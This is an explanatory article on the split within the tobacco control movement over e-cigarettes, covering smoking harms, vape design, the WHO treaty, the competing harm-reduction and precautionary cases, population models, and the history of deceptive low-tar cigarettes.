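# The dispute over e-cigarettes within the tobacco control movement

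## Smoking, nicotine and the arrival of e-cigarettes

The dispute over e-cigarettes divides the tobacco control movement, which is made up of the researchers, charities, doctors' bodies and officials who work to reduce smoking and its harm. For decades they campaigned together against cigarettes and the companies that make them. When e-cigarettes came into wide use in the 2010s, they split over what to do about a product that gives smokers nicotine without burning tobacco. Some wanted smokers to switch to it. Others distrusted the product and its makers, and wanted people to stop using nicotine altogether. Both sides accept that most of the damage from a cigarette comes from the smoke.

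### What kills smokers

Burning tobacco gives off gases and fine particles that contain thousands of chemicals, many of them absent from the unburned leaf. The sticky particles, collectively called tar, paralyze and can kill the cilia, the tiny hairs that sweep the airways clean. Toxins in the tar then travel deeper into the lungs, where they can lead to emphysema, bronchitis and cancer. Carbon monoxide, one of the gases, replaces oxygen in the blood and makes the heart work harder. *Clinical study protocol on electronic cigarettes and nicotine pouches for smoking cessation*, the plan for a trial in Pakistan, gives this standard account.

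Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). A study in The Lancet put deaths from smoking-related illness at about 8 million in 2023, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Second-hand smoke causes 1.7 mln deaths globally* (September 2026). Both numbers are modeled estimates for roughly the same period, so the difference between them does not indicate a rise. About 1.2 billion people use tobacco, some 80 percent of them in low- and middle-income countries. Tobacco kills up to half of users who do not quit, according to WHO's *Tobacco factsheet* (2025).

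Nicotine keeps people smoking. Michael Russell, a psychiatrist at the Maudsley hospital in London, did the most to establish this. According to an obituary in *News analysis*, he published a paper in 1971 concluding that nicotine was the driving force behind smoking. By 1974, with the biochemist Colin Feyerabend, he could measure precisely how much nicotine smokers took in. He came to realise that smokers adjust their puffing to keep their nicotine at the level they are used to, which was one reason to doubt the low-tar cigarettes that the industry was then selling. He also persuaded a drug company to make the first nicotine chewing gum, the start of what doctors now call nicotine replacement therapy (NRT), which includes licensed patches, gum and similar products for people who want to stop smoking.

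In 1976 Russell wrote his best-known sentence, "People smoke for nicotine but they die from the tar." "Tar" here is shorthand for smoke in general, since carbon monoxide is also harmful but is not part of tar. Read that way, the second half of the sentence has held up very well. The Office of the Surgeon General (2014), which advises the American public on health, concluded that cigarettes and other burned products cause the overwhelming majority of tobacco deaths in the United States.

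The first half, that people smoke for nicotine, is less secure. If nicotine were the only reason, smokers should have quickly abandoned cigarettes for a cleaner source of it. *Why Don’t More Smokers Switch to Using E-Cigarettes* raised this question when about 8.7 million adults in Great Britain smoked and only around 16.4 percent of them used e-cigarettes. Either the devices available then delivered nicotine poorly or people also smoke for other reasons, and probably both are true.

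Nicotine is not harmless either. *Effects of a Nicotine Fact Sheet on Perceived Risk of Nicotine* tested a fact sheet stating that nicotine is not the main cause of harm from smoking, but that it can harm a fetus and may do lasting harm to adolescent brains. WHO also lists a higher cardiovascular risk. Specialists disagree about how much long-term damage nicotine does to healthy adults. Britain's Royal College of Physicians found little evidence of such damage that could be separated from the effects of the other constituents of smoke. Glantz (2024), an American tobacco researcher and one of the most persistent critics of e-cigarettes, objected in *Why does the Royal College of Physicians report on ecigs and harm* that the College had drawn on a small fraction of the available research.

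### How an e-cigarette works

An e-cigarette, or vape, is a battery-powered device that heats a liquid into an aerosol for the user to inhale, normally without burning anything. A tank, pod or cartridge holds the liquid, and a small heating element called an atomizer is in contact with it, usually through an absorbent wick. Pressing a button or drawing on the mouthpiece sends current through the element. The liquid at its surface turns to vapor, which condenses into tiny droplets as it cools on the way to the mouth.

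About 95 percent of a typical e-cigarette liquid is propylene glycol and glycerin, which form the visible cloud. The rest is flavoring, other additives and, usually, nicotine, which most makers extract from tobacco and some now synthesize. Many newer liquids use nicotine salts, made by adding an acid such as benzoic acid. The acid makes the aerosol less harsh on the throat and a strong dose easier to inhale. The first e-cigarettes looked like cigarettes and delivered rather little nicotine. Refillable tanks, adjustable high-power devices and small pods followed, and nicotine delivery generally rose. A finding about one kind of device may therefore not apply to another.

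Because e-cigarettes don't burn anything, their aerosol lacks tar in the usual sense and has little or none of the carbon monoxide found in smoke. However, heating the liquid can produce formaldehyde, acetaldehyde and acrolein, which are also in smoke. The amounts depend on the temperature and the liquid's ingredients. The device's metal parts can also shed lead, nickel and antimony.

Campaigners have drawn opposite conclusions from this chemistry. Smith, Ikegwuonu and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence use in E-cigarettes debates*, examined what organizations told the Scottish government and parliament as they prepared new rules. The charity Children in Scotland warned that secondhand aerosol from some devices may contain more of certain harmful metals than cigarette smoke does. Cancer Research UK replied, in effect, that the toxicants are usually present at far lower levels than in smoke.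 Both statements can be true, because a badly made device can emit more of one metal than a cigarette does, but far less of nearly everything else. The effect on health depends on the total.

In 1963 an American, Herbert Gilbert, applied for a patent on a smokeless, tobacco-free cigarette, but he never got it to market. Hon Lik, a Chinese pharmacist whose father died of lung cancer, is usually credited with the modern design and registered a patent in 2003. Hon meant it as an alternative to smoking but ended up both smoking and vaping, which researchers call dual use. E-cigarettes reached Europe and the United States around 2006. There were about 7 million adult users worldwide in 2011 and more than 100 million according to a 2025 WHO estimate. Small firms built the early market, but the cigarette companies soon followed. MarkTen, which Philip Morris had been working on since 1990, went on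 sale in 2013.

### The movement before vaping

By then tobacco control had been under way for half a century. Richard Doll and other researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s. The Royal College of Physicians published a report on smoking in 1962. ARNS's *RCP report on tobacco harm reduction and electronic cigarettes* describes it as the first to set out a full list of measures against the epidemic. The US Surgeon General's report followed in 1964.

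The measures the movement settled on are mostly meant to make cigarettes expensive, inconvenient and unglamorous. Since 2007, WHO has grouped them under the name MPOWER: monitor use, protect people from smoke, offer help with quitting, warn of the dangers, enforce advertising bans, and raise taxes. Governments have adopted some of these measures faster than others, according to WHO figures.

| Measure | Countries that meet WHO's standard |
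|---|---|
| Large graphic health warnings on packs | 110 |
| Comprehensive smoke-free laws | 79 |
| Complete bans on advertising, promotion and sponsorship | 68 |
| Tax of at least 75 percent of the retail price | 41 |
| Comprehensive services to help people quit, with costs at least partly covered | 31 |

WHO calls taxes the most cost-effective of these. Smoking fell substantially where governments pursued the program seriously. In the United States, 42.4 percent of adults smoked in 1965 and 11.6 percent in 2022, though e-cigarettes were on sale late in that period and people disagree about how much they contributed to the decline.

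WHO is the movement's main international body. In Britain the best-known campaign group is Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), which the Royal College of Physicians set up in 1971. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids lobbies from Washington for taxes, advertising limits and smoke-free laws. Truth Initiative, also American, grew out of the 1998 legal settlement between US states and the cigarette companies, and is known for anti-smoking advertisements aimed at young people. These organizations differed in style and funding, but before vaping they seldom disagreed in public about what to ask governments for.

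A common opponent helped unite the tobacco control movement. An academic whom Smith and colleagues interviewed said of the old days, "we knew who the enemy was, the enemy was the tobacco industry." Evidence supported this hostility. An expert committee that reviewed the tobacco companies' own documents for WHO found that the companies had deliberately worked for years to subvert health policy.

Despite their agreement, tobacco control advocates had never been forced to decide whether their aim was to end smoking or to end nicotine addiction. The two aims were much the same in practice as long as nearly everyone who took nicotine for pleasure got it from tobacco, mostly from cigarettes. A few people raised the question early. In 2006, before many smokers had seen an e-cigarette, *Tobacco harm reduction* argued that standard treatment left those who could not give up nicotine with two options,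 "quit or die", and proposed smokeless tobacco as a third. NRT existed, but American labels limited its use to 10 to 12 weeks. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents, described a profession that agreed on combining NRT, counseling and measures such as taxes and smoke-free laws, but disagreed about the role of new reduced-harm products. Smith and colleagues suspect that earlier scholars overestimated how far members of the old coalition shared values, and the ease with which it split suggests they are right.

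### What the treaty provides

The movement's largest joint achievement is the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), a binding treaty that WHO's member states adopted in 2003. It came into force on February 27, 2005, and had 183 parties as of March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. The United States is not a party. The treaty contains most of the movement's program, including price and tax measures (Article 6), smoke-free places (Article 8), advertising (Article 13) and help with quitting (Article 14).

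Both sides of the e-cigarette dispute quote the treaty, and each can find some support in its wording. Article 1(d), in the text that WHO (2003) put before its member states, defines tobacco control as "a range of supply, demand and harm reduction strategies" intended to improve a population's health by eliminating or reducing its consumption of tobacco products and its exposure to tobacco smoke. Supporters of e-cigarettes often point out that this definition makes harm reduction part of tobacco control. But the treaty does not define "harm reduction", and Article 5.2(b) obliges governments to adopt policies for preventing and reducing "nicotine addiction" as well as tobacco consumption and exposure to smoke. People who want nicotine use to end can base their case on that obligation.

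It is also unclear whether an e-cigarette is a "tobacco product". Article 1(f) limits the term to products made entirely or partly from leaf tobacco, for smoking, sucking, chewing or snuffing. Nicotine that comes from tobacco leaf arguably meets the first condition, but synthetic nicotine does not, and inhaling an aerosol does not clearly count as any of the four uses. The negotiators finished the text in March 2003, the year of Hon Lik's patent, and presumably did not have vaping in mind. Member states have had to debate the question at later meetings.

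Article 5.3 requires governments, when they set and carry out tobacco policy, to protect it from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In November 2008 the Conference of the Parties (COP), the regular meeting of the treaty's members, adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*. Their first principle is that the conflict between the industry's interests and those of public health is fundamental and irreconcilable. They therefore advise officials to meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. They also advise officials to refuse partnerships, voluntary codes and draft laws that come from the companies, and to take no money from them. Governments are expected to follow this advice as far as national law allows.

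Both the article and the guidelines address governments, but many researchers and charities follow the same rule. The rule was easy to follow for cigarettes, because the companies made nothing that health campaigners wanted, but e-cigarettes complicated it. Article 1(e) defines the tobacco industry as the makers, wholesale distributors and importers of tobacco products. A cigarette company that also sells vapes clearly fits that definition, while an independent vape firm may well fall outside it, depending on how one reads Article 1(f).

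### The two camps

The harm-reduction camp wants e-cigarettes to be available and recommended to adult smokers, because smoke causes most tobacco deaths and many smokers have tried and failed to give up nicotine. Its members will accept continued nicotine addiction if fewer people die.

The precautionary camp wants to tightly restrict or ban e-cigarettes and end nicotine use, because the long-term effects are uncertain, teenagers take up the devices, and cigarette companies profit from them. Its members would rather continue with taxes, smoke-free laws and treatment than risk the movement's gains on a new addictive product.

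Opponents often call the second group the abstinence camp. Few of its members use the term for themselves, and it fits some of them badly. Smith and colleagues analyzed 121 written submissions and interviewed 26 people, and found only a small number who objected to nicotine addiction in principle. Many of those who wanted the lightest regulation had a financial stake in the market. Most interviewees placed themselves between these two positions. They worried about young people or about the tobacco companies, and were prepared to change their minds. One health-service body had dropped its call for very strong regulation after following British data for years and seeing no sign that vaping led children to smoke. The sample is small and Scottish, and people like to describe themselves as moderate, so the study cannot establish how opinion divides worldwide.

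Institutions are also hard to sort. WHO is close to the precautionary camp because it calls e-cigarettes harmful and wants decisive action to prevent their uptake. The Royal College of Physicians' *E-cigarettes and harm reduction* (2024) is mainly on the other side, since it concludes that the evidence that e-cigarettes help people quit smoking has become much stronger. But it also calls for prompt measures against youth vaping, provided they do not undermine use by adults trying to quit smoking.

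## The case for switching smokers to e-cigarettes

Supporters of switching point to the smokers who have not quit under existing policies. Britain's smoking rate halved in the 35 years before the Royal College of Physicians published *Nicotine without smoke* (2016), but millions of people there still smoked. After the age of 35, each year of smoking shortens life by about three months on average, so someone who stops at 45 instead of 55 gains roughly two and a half years. The College considered giving up nicotine altogether the best outcome, but argued that smokers who switched to a smoke-free source of nicotine would benefit nearly as much and could do so sooner.

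### Smokers who do not quit

Franck, Filion and colleagues (2016) report in *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* that just over 15 percent of motivated smokers who use a stop-smoking therapy are still off cigarettes after a year. They think the rate is so low partly because patches and gum supply nicotine without the rest of the habit, such as the hand-to-mouth movement, the visible cloud and the company of other smokers. E-cigarettes preserve most of these parts of the habit.

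*Potential deaths averted in USA by replacing cigarettes with e-cigarettes* (Levy and colleagues, 2018) modeled a mass switch to vaping. In a response to the paper, Margaret Barnes, an oncologist who also treats hospice patients, described the smokers supporters have in mind. Barnes recommends vaping to patients who have made real attempts with patches, gum and prescription drugs and still smoke, and reported that their lung function improved, though this is one doctor's impression. The 15 percent figure covers a single course of treatment, and smokers can try again, so it doesn't show that the other 85 percent cannot quit. The case for switching depends only on the weaker claim that many of them won't quit soon.

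Supporters rank nicotine products by harm on a scale often called the continuum of risk. Cigarettes and other burned tobacco are at the top, and licensed patches and gum are at the bottom. Most supporters put e-cigarettes near the bottom, commonly at about 5 percent of the harm of smoking. They argue that vaping by smokers should be compared with continued smoking, not with breathing clean air. Etter (2015), in *E-cigarettes*, wrote that vaporizers "do not need to be safe, only safer than cigarettes."

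Some regulators also accept the scale. Mitch Zeller, who directed the tobacco center at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), often spoke of a continuum of risk. The R Street Institute's *Letter to Mitch Zeller* (2018) applied this idea to teenagers, arguing that if burned products are much more dangerous, officials should never discuss the rise in teenage vaping without mentioning the fall in teenage smoking.

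### Swedish snus

Sweden offers an older example of smokers switching to a less harmful product. Snus is a moist ground tobacco that users hold under the lip. As Swedish men used more of it, fewer of them smoked and their rates of tobacco-related disease fell. Rodu, an American advocate of tobacco harm reduction, concluded in the 2011 review *The scientific foundation for tobacco harm reduction, 2006-2011* that snus was a key factor in the decline of smoking in both Sweden and Norway. Swedes have also used snus long enough for epidemiologists to look for diseases that take decades to develop, which they cannot yet do for vaping.

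Researchers have disagreed about how much smokeless tobacco raises the risk of cancer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 2007 that it causes cancers of the mouth and pancreas. Members of the agency's working group then pooled the studies and estimated that users had 1.8 times the usual risk of mouth cancer and 1.6 times the usual risk of pancreatic cancer. Peter Lee and Jan Hamling included more studies. When they counted only those that adjusted for smoking and drinking, the ratio for mouth cancer was 1.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Later evidence has favored the lower estimates for pancreatic cancer. A 2011 analysis co-written by Paolo Boffetta, who had led the earlier, higher estimate, put the ratio at 0.98.

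The findings on heart attack and stroke are harder to dismiss. Boffetta and a colleague found that smokeless tobacco users had no overall increase in heart attacks, but a 13 percent higher risk of fatal ones and a 40 percent higher risk of fatal stroke. Rodu suspected that unrecorded smoking explained the higher risks. Most of the data came from one American study whose smokeless tobacco users also had more emphysema and lung cancer, diseases closely tied to smoking. The suspicion seems reasonable, and even if smokeless tobacco does cause these increases, the risks are far below those of smoking.

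The Swedish precedent has limits. Nobody inhales snus, so evidence from its users cannot show what years of inhaling aerosol do to the lungs. Sweden also used ordinary tobacco control measures, whose effect is hard to separate from that of snus. The Swedish findings also do not apply to all smokeless tobacco. In South Asia, makers have less control over fermentation and often add areca nut, and users suffer more disease.

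### The interests of smokers

Part of the case is moral. Franck and colleagues argued that people need accurate information about the risks to decide for themselves. Telling smokers that vaping is as bad as smoking, or letting them think so, therefore wrongs them. It also gives them a reason to keep smoking, so even people who care only about reducing total deaths should object.

*Balancing Consideration of the Risks and Benefits of E-Cigarettes* (2021), an essay by 15 tobacco researchers, complained that most smokers in the United States had come to consider vaping at least as dangerous as smoking. One of the essay's authors told Medical Xpress (2021) that 70 percent of American news coverage of vaping mentioned the risks to children, while 37 percent mentioned possible benefits for adult smokers.

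Franck and colleagues answered the objection that addiction undermines free choice by arguing that addiction matters less when the choice is between two sources of nicotine than when it is between nicotine and nothing. They conceded that the argument from autonomy would weaken if many users were teenagers or had never smoked. They also compared vaping with needle exchanges, which reduce disease among people who inject drugs without requiring them to stop. The comparison is imperfect because no large companies profit from needle exchanges and few outsiders see anyone using one.

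Smoking is also increasingly a habit of people with less money and education. In the United States, 20.2 percent of construction workers smoke, compared with 5.8 percent of people in finance and insurance, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Rates are also often high among people with mental illness or disabilities. Kenneth Warner, a health policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks this explains some of the lack of urgency about smoking. In *Who's Smoking Now, and Why It Matters*, he pointed out that college graduates rarely see anyone smoke and may well believe the problem is largely solved.

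Vaping may not help the people who smoke most. Researchers at Boston University and the University of Southern California found that Black, Hispanic and poorer American smokers were less likely than others to use e-cigarettes to quit, and more likely to think e-cigarettes were at least as harmful as cigarettes. The direct evidence on whether vaping narrows the gap is inconclusive, according to slides from the International Health Economics Association (2025). There is good reason to think poorer smokers have the most to gain from vaping, but little evidence so far that they are benefiting.

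### The population sum

A policy that is good for smokers could still be bad for the population if it drew in enough people who would otherwise have used no nicotine. To do more good than harm, its total benefit to smokers must exceed its total harm to these new users.

Let the harm of smoking be 1 and the harm of vaping be r. Suppose that s people who would have kept smoking switch fully to vaping. Another v people vape who would have used nothing, and g of those go on to smoke. Each switcher gains 1 − r. Each new user who only vapes loses r, and each one who ends up smoking loses 1. So:

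Net benefit = s(1 − r) − (v − g)r − g

Suppose 100 smokers switch to vaping and 200 nonsmokers start vaping. If vaping does 5 percent of the harm of smoking and 10 of the new vapers go on to smoke, the net benefit is 95 − 9.5 − 10 = 75.5, equivalent to about 75 smokers escaping all harm. If vaping does 30 percent of the harm and 40 go on to smoke, the result is a net loss, 70 − 48 − 40 = −18. Either change alone would still leave a net benefit. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates of what has happened.

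| Harm of vaping (r) | 10 new vapers go on to smoke | 40 new vapers go on to smoke |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +75.5 | +47 |
| 0.3 | +3 | −18 |

The formula is equivalent to (s − g)(1 − r) − vr. Each new smoker therefore cancels the benefit from one switcher, however safe vaping is, and each new vaper lowers the result by r, whether or not that person goes on to smoke.

Franck and colleagues used a simpler published version, the "risk/use equilibrium," which leaves out new smokers. If a product is 95 percent safer than cigarettes, 20 users suffer as much harm as one smoker, so one smoker's switch offsets the harm to 19 new vapers. Franck and colleagues concluded that vaping was unlikely to do net harm, because so many people would have to take it up. At r = 0.3, however, one switch offsets the harm to little more than two new vapers.

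The calculation leaves out dual use, which may bring little or no benefit. It also leaves out harm already done, so a 60-year-old who switches counts as much as a 30-year-old, though the older smoker has less to gain. It assumes that all the switchers would otherwise have kept smoking. If 30 of the 100 would have quit nicotine anyway, the first result drops from 75.5 to 45.5. Some teenagers who vape would have smoked if e-cigarettes did not exist, and the calculation leaves out their benefit too.

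### The published models

More elaborate versions follow a population by age over many years. Warner and Mendez (2019), in *E-cigarettes*, assumed that vaping makes Americans 2 percent more likely to start smoking in any year and makes smokers 10 percent more likely to quit. About 4.35 percent of smokers were quitting each year, so a 10 percent increase adds less than half a percentage point. On these assumptions, the population gains almost 3.3 million life-years by 2070. According to the University of Michigan's *Vaping's potential to benefit public health exceeds its risks*, quitting adds over 3.5 million and extra smoking by young people takes away 260,000.

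Warner and Mendez then made the assumptions less favorable. They assumed that smoking initiation rose 6 percent, quitting rose 5 percent, and everyone who quit by vaping lost a tenth of the health benefit. Under these assumptions, the gain fell to about 580,000 life-years.

Glantz (2018), in *When assessing models that estimate the effects of e-cigarettes*, objected that Warner and Mendez's result followed from their inputs. He read the literature as showing that e-cigarettes reduced quitting by about 20 percent, and said they had never tested a reduction. He also accused them of treating vaping as harmless. Warner and Mendez replied that their base case gave vaping no risk because most people who quit smoking by vaping later stop vaping as well. They added that if 40 percent of those quitters vaped for life at a quarter of the risk of smoking, a tenth of the benefit would be lost. They also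 noted that American smoking had fallen unusually fast in the years when vaping spread, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that vaping discourages quitting.

Glantz was right that Warner and Mendez's "worst case" still assumed that vaping helps people quit, which makes their finding of a net benefit much less surprising. Warner and Mendez said that every model would show a net harm if vaping reduced quitting. But most trials since then have found that e-cigarettes help people stop smoking, so a 20 percent reduction in quitting is now harder to defend as an assumption.

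The National Academies' *Public Health Consequences of E-Cigarettes* (2018) supports the two modelers less than it may appear to, because its committee used their model, included Mendez as a member, and warned that the outputs were not precise forecasts.

In *A Magic Bullet?*, Mendez and Warner (2021) later ran their model with 360 combinations of assumptions. In 357 of them, vaping saved between 143,000 and 65 million life-years by 2100. Because the modelers chose the combinations, this result does not mean that vaping has a 99 percent probability of benefit. The savings were often a small fraction of the toll of smoking, and Mendez and Warner said that taxes, smoke-free laws and the other established measures would still be necessary.

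Levy and colleagues got much larger numbers by supposing that vaping replaced most American smoking within ten years and calculating the effects through 2100. In their optimistic scenario, 5 percent of people still smoke and vaping has 5 percent of the excess risk of smoking. This prevents 6.6 million premature deaths and adds 86.7 million years of life. Their pessimistic scenario still prevents 1.6 million premature deaths, even though 10 percent of people still smoke, vaping has 40 percent of the excess risk, and young people take up vaping at one and a half times the rate at which they would have taken up smoking.

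Glantz (2017), in *Assuming ecigs will cut smoking does not prove that ecigs will save*, called this a tautology. He entered the same fall in smoking into the model's spreadsheet without any vaping, as if taxes, smoke-free laws and media campaigns had caused it, and calculated that 7.0 million deaths would be prevented. Matthew Peters, an Australian respiratory physician, said the model's "pessimistic" figure of a 60 percent reduction in harm was hopeful. Even with that figure, he said, the model showed 15-year-old girls losing years of life overall.

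Levy and colleagues replied that they had meant to show what switching could achieve, not to make a prediction, because their other modeling suggested that traditional policies alone would not bring smoking close to zero. They also said that Peters had offered no evidence for a higher risk. The defense is fair, but it means that the paper estimates only the value of a successful switch and does not show whether one would happen.

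One prominent model supports the opposite conclusion. Soneji and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use*, estimated that American vaping in 2014 would cause a net loss of roughly 1.5 million years of life. It would lead 2,070 more adults to quit and 168,000 more young people to become smokers, or about 81 new smokers for each extra quitter. Because new smokers so outnumbered quitters, raising the assumed harm of vaping from 5 to 50 percent of the harm of smoking made the loss only slightly larger.

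The model's totals for quitting and starting smoking in 2014 were close to those in national surveys. This tests how well the model describes smoking in general, but not the effect of vaping. *Estimating the Population Health Impact of Recently Introduced Modified Risk Tobacco Products*, a comparison of several models, criticized the assumption that only smokers who had tried to quit in the past year would switch to e-cigarettes.

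The main estimate in a German application of *The smoking and vaping model* (2023) is that vaping prevents about 292,000 deaths between 2012 and 2060. This result depends most on the multiplier for quitting smoking. Halving that multiplier changes the result to about 769,000 extra deaths, whereas raising or lowering the assumed rate at which people start smoking by half changes the main estimate by less than a fifth.

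Economists also give a conditional answer on whether to tax or subsidize e-cigarettes. In *Optimal Regulation of E-cigarettes*, Allcott and Rafkin (2021) found only limited switching between vaping and smoking in American data on sales and use, and the health experts they surveyed thought vaping more harmful than earlier estimates suggested. In their simulations, the best tax on e-cigarettes was on average higher than had been usual. A subsidy was better if vaping replaces more smoking than they found and is safer than the experts believed.

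## The case for caution and for ending nicotine use

Most of these models count deaths or lost years of life, so they don't count addiction that doesn't shorten lives. The precautionary camp thinks they should. Its members also distrust the companies that promote vaping as a safer choice. Much of that distrust goes back to "light" cigarettes, which many smokers bought wrongly believing they were less dangerous.

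### Addiction as a harm

People who are addicted to nicotine have to keep buying it, feel ill without it and often cannot stop when they want to. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids worries most about young people. *E-cigarettes* warns that some devices contain as much nicotine as 20 packs of cigarettes, and it treats frequent use by teenagers as a sign of addiction. It also says nicotine can impair learning, memory and attention while the brain is developing, until about age 25, and can make addiction to other drugs more likely.

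Teenagers who vape can take in a lot of nicotine. *Nicotine Exposure From Smoking Tobacco and Vaping Among Adolescents* measured the breakdown products of nicotine in urine. The average was 3.10 units in those who only vaped, 3.78 in those who only smoked and 0.19 in those who did neither. The difference between vapers and smokers was not statistically significant. High intake does not necessarily mean addiction, and intake varied widely within each group.

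The population sum in the previous section can include addiction. Let *a* be the harm of being addicted, on a scale where the other harm of smoking is 1. Smokers who switch to vaping stay addicted, so *a* makes no difference to them. If every new vaper becomes addicted, the net benefit falls by *v* × *a*. In the first example, 200 new vapers left a net benefit of 75.5, so addiction would have to be about 38 percent as bad as the other harm of smoking to cancel it. If vaping does 30 percent of the harm of smoking, the net benefit is only 3, and addiction would cancel it by being 1.5 percent as bad.

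There is no agreed way to measure *a*. Most people tolerate dependence on caffeine, which suggests they would set *a* low if nicotine did no other damage, though caffeine is generally easier to give up. Whatever the value of *a*, the argument is much stronger against recruiting new users than against letting smokers switch.

### New users, dual users and unknown effects

Many in the precautionary camp accept that an individual smoker can benefit from switching. TobaccoTactics' *Harm Reduction*, a web page from a University of Bath research group that monitors the tobacco industry, concedes that smokers who cannot quit can lower their risk by switching completely to a less harmful product. But it argues that a product only counts as harm reduction if the population as a whole benefits, and that e-cigarettes could fail this test if smokers who would otherwise have quit kept smoking and vaped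 as well.

Dual use seems to bring little benefit in practice. *Comparison of Nicotine and Toxicant Exposure in Users of Electronic Cigarettes* (Goniewicz, Smith and colleagues, 2018) analyzed urine samples from 5,105 American adults. Dual users smoked an average of 15.1 cigarettes a day, compared with 15.4 for people who only smoked. Only a fifth of the dual users vaped every day, so most were smokers who occasionally vaped. *Biomarkers of Toxicant Exposure among Youth* (Hammond, Reid and colleagues, 2025) found that teenagers who smoked and vaped had about the same exposure to toxicants as those who only smoked. Neither study can show that vaping kept anyone from quitting, because each examined people at a single time. Some dual users may have been partway through switching to vaping.

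The long-term effects of vaping are also unknown. Hammond and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence yet on whether it causes cancer, heart disease or chronic lung disease, because these take years to appear. Laboratory studies have found that the aerosol can cause inflammation and affect blood vessels and clotting, so such harm is at least plausible. Most adult vapers used to smoke, so it will be hard to tell which product caused a later disease. The precautionary camp concludes that sellers should have to show their products are safe enough before millions of people use them.

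Its members also doubt that cigarette companies want smoking to end. According to TobaccoTactics, British American Tobacco told investors that newer products were an "additive opportunity" that could bring in new nicotine users and give smokers "new consumption moments", including in places that ban smoking. The company's 2014 annual report described tobacco as still at the core of its business, as Medical Xpress' *BMJ investigation examines bitter dispute over e-cigarettes in the public health community* (2015) noted. A company that sells both products can profit from smokers who switch and from those who vape at work and smoke at home.

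### How low-tar cigarettes misled everyone

In the 1950s researchers linked smoking to lung cancer and found that painting tobacco tar on the backs of mice could cause tumors. Many smokers quit, but most could not or did not want to. Cigarette makers added filters and began to lower the tar their cigarettes produced in tests. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), usually called Monograph 13, gives the fullest account of what followed.

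Health officials supported the change. In 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would probably be less harmful, as *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* recounts. British officials also encouraged smokers to switch. In Australia, public health authorities published the tar levels of cigarettes from 1967, and packs carried the numbers until 2006, according to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*. If smokers had inhaled less tar, they would probably have had less cancer, but officials wrongly assumed that a machine's reading showed how much smokers inhaled.

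The Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that polices advertising, tested cigarettes with a machine that took a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Tobacco industry researchers had chosen the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, to compare the cigarettes of the time. Between 1968 and 1997, the sales-weighted average tar reading for American cigarettes fell 44 percent, from 21.6 to 12.0 milligrams. Companies generally called a brand "light" if it scored between about 6 and 15 milligrams, and "ultra-light" if it scored lower.

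Much of the improvement came from tiny ventilation holes in the paper around the filter. When the machine drew a slow puff, air entered through the holes and diluted the smoke. A smoker's lips or fingers could easily cover the holes, and a harder puff pulled in a higher proportion of smoke. Makers could get almost any reading they wanted by changing the number or size of the holes.

Faster-burning paper and a longer wrapper over the filter also lowered machine readings, because the machine took fewer puffs. Among twelve leading Canadian brands, the number of puffs per cigarette fell from 9.8 to 8.8 between 1969 and 1974, while the tar reading fell by 13.6 percent. The tobacco often contained as much nicotine as before. Some brands with a machine reading of only 0.1 milligrams of nicotine had between 8.7 and 11.2 milligrams in the tobacco, compared with an American average of 10.2.

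When a cigarette gave smokers less nicotine than they were used to, they compensated by taking bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs, covering the filter's ventilation holes, or smoking more cigarettes. Smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so smokers who restored their nicotine intake also restored their tar intake. In machine tests, a cigarette gave 16.0 milligrams of tar for each milligram of nicotine in 1968 and 13.5 in 1997. A smoker whose nicotine intake stayed the same would therefore have cut their tar intake by about 16 percent, not 44 percent. The actual reduction may have been even smaller, because the ratio differed little between brands when researchers tested them under realistic conditions.

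Blood tests of smokers in the general population also showed little or no relationship between the nicotine rating of their brand and their level of cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine. The National Cancer Institute concluded that people who chose to change brands appeared to compensate completely.

The companies understood this well before the public did. A 1961 memo by Hugh Wakeham shows that they expected smokers to try to preserve their nicotine intake. In 1975 a comparison of Marlboro and Marlboro Lights found that smokers got the same tar and nicotine from both. Cigarettes that really delivered less had lost customers, so engineers worked on designs that scored low in machine tests but let smokers get as much nicotine as they needed. The companies also had ideas for removing particular poisons, such as treating tobacco with palladium, but did not develop them into products with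 proven benefits. They could not easily advertise a safer cigarette while denying that ordinary ones caused disease. Instead, they aimed light brands at smokers who were thinking of quitting.

Early studies in several populations found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes than among other smokers. But smokers who chose light brands were often more concerned about their health, and may have been more likely to quit during the study. Adjusting for the number of cigarettes smoked could also make light brands look safer than they were. If someone went from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 25 light ones, a study would compare them with people who smoked 25 regular ones.

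The wider trends were much less encouraging. The American Cancer Society ran two large studies more than 20 years apart. Smokers in the second used cigarettes with much lower tar readings, yet their risk of lung cancer was higher, even after adjustment for how much and how long they had smoked. Lung cancer deaths among white American men did not peak until 1990. Monograph 13 concluded that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had brought no evident public health benefit. It left some questions open because falling death rates among younger people in Britain suggested that later generations of smokers might fare differently.

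### The 2006 ruling and the end of "light" labels

The US government sued the major cigarette companies under a racketeering law. The nine-month trial included live testimony from 84 witnesses and nearly 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for more than 50 years, according to *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief the Department of Justice later filed with the Supreme Court. She also found that the companies had known for decades that filtered and low-tar cigarettes did not meaningfully lower the risk, and had distorted the truth about these cigarettes to discourage smokers from quitting.

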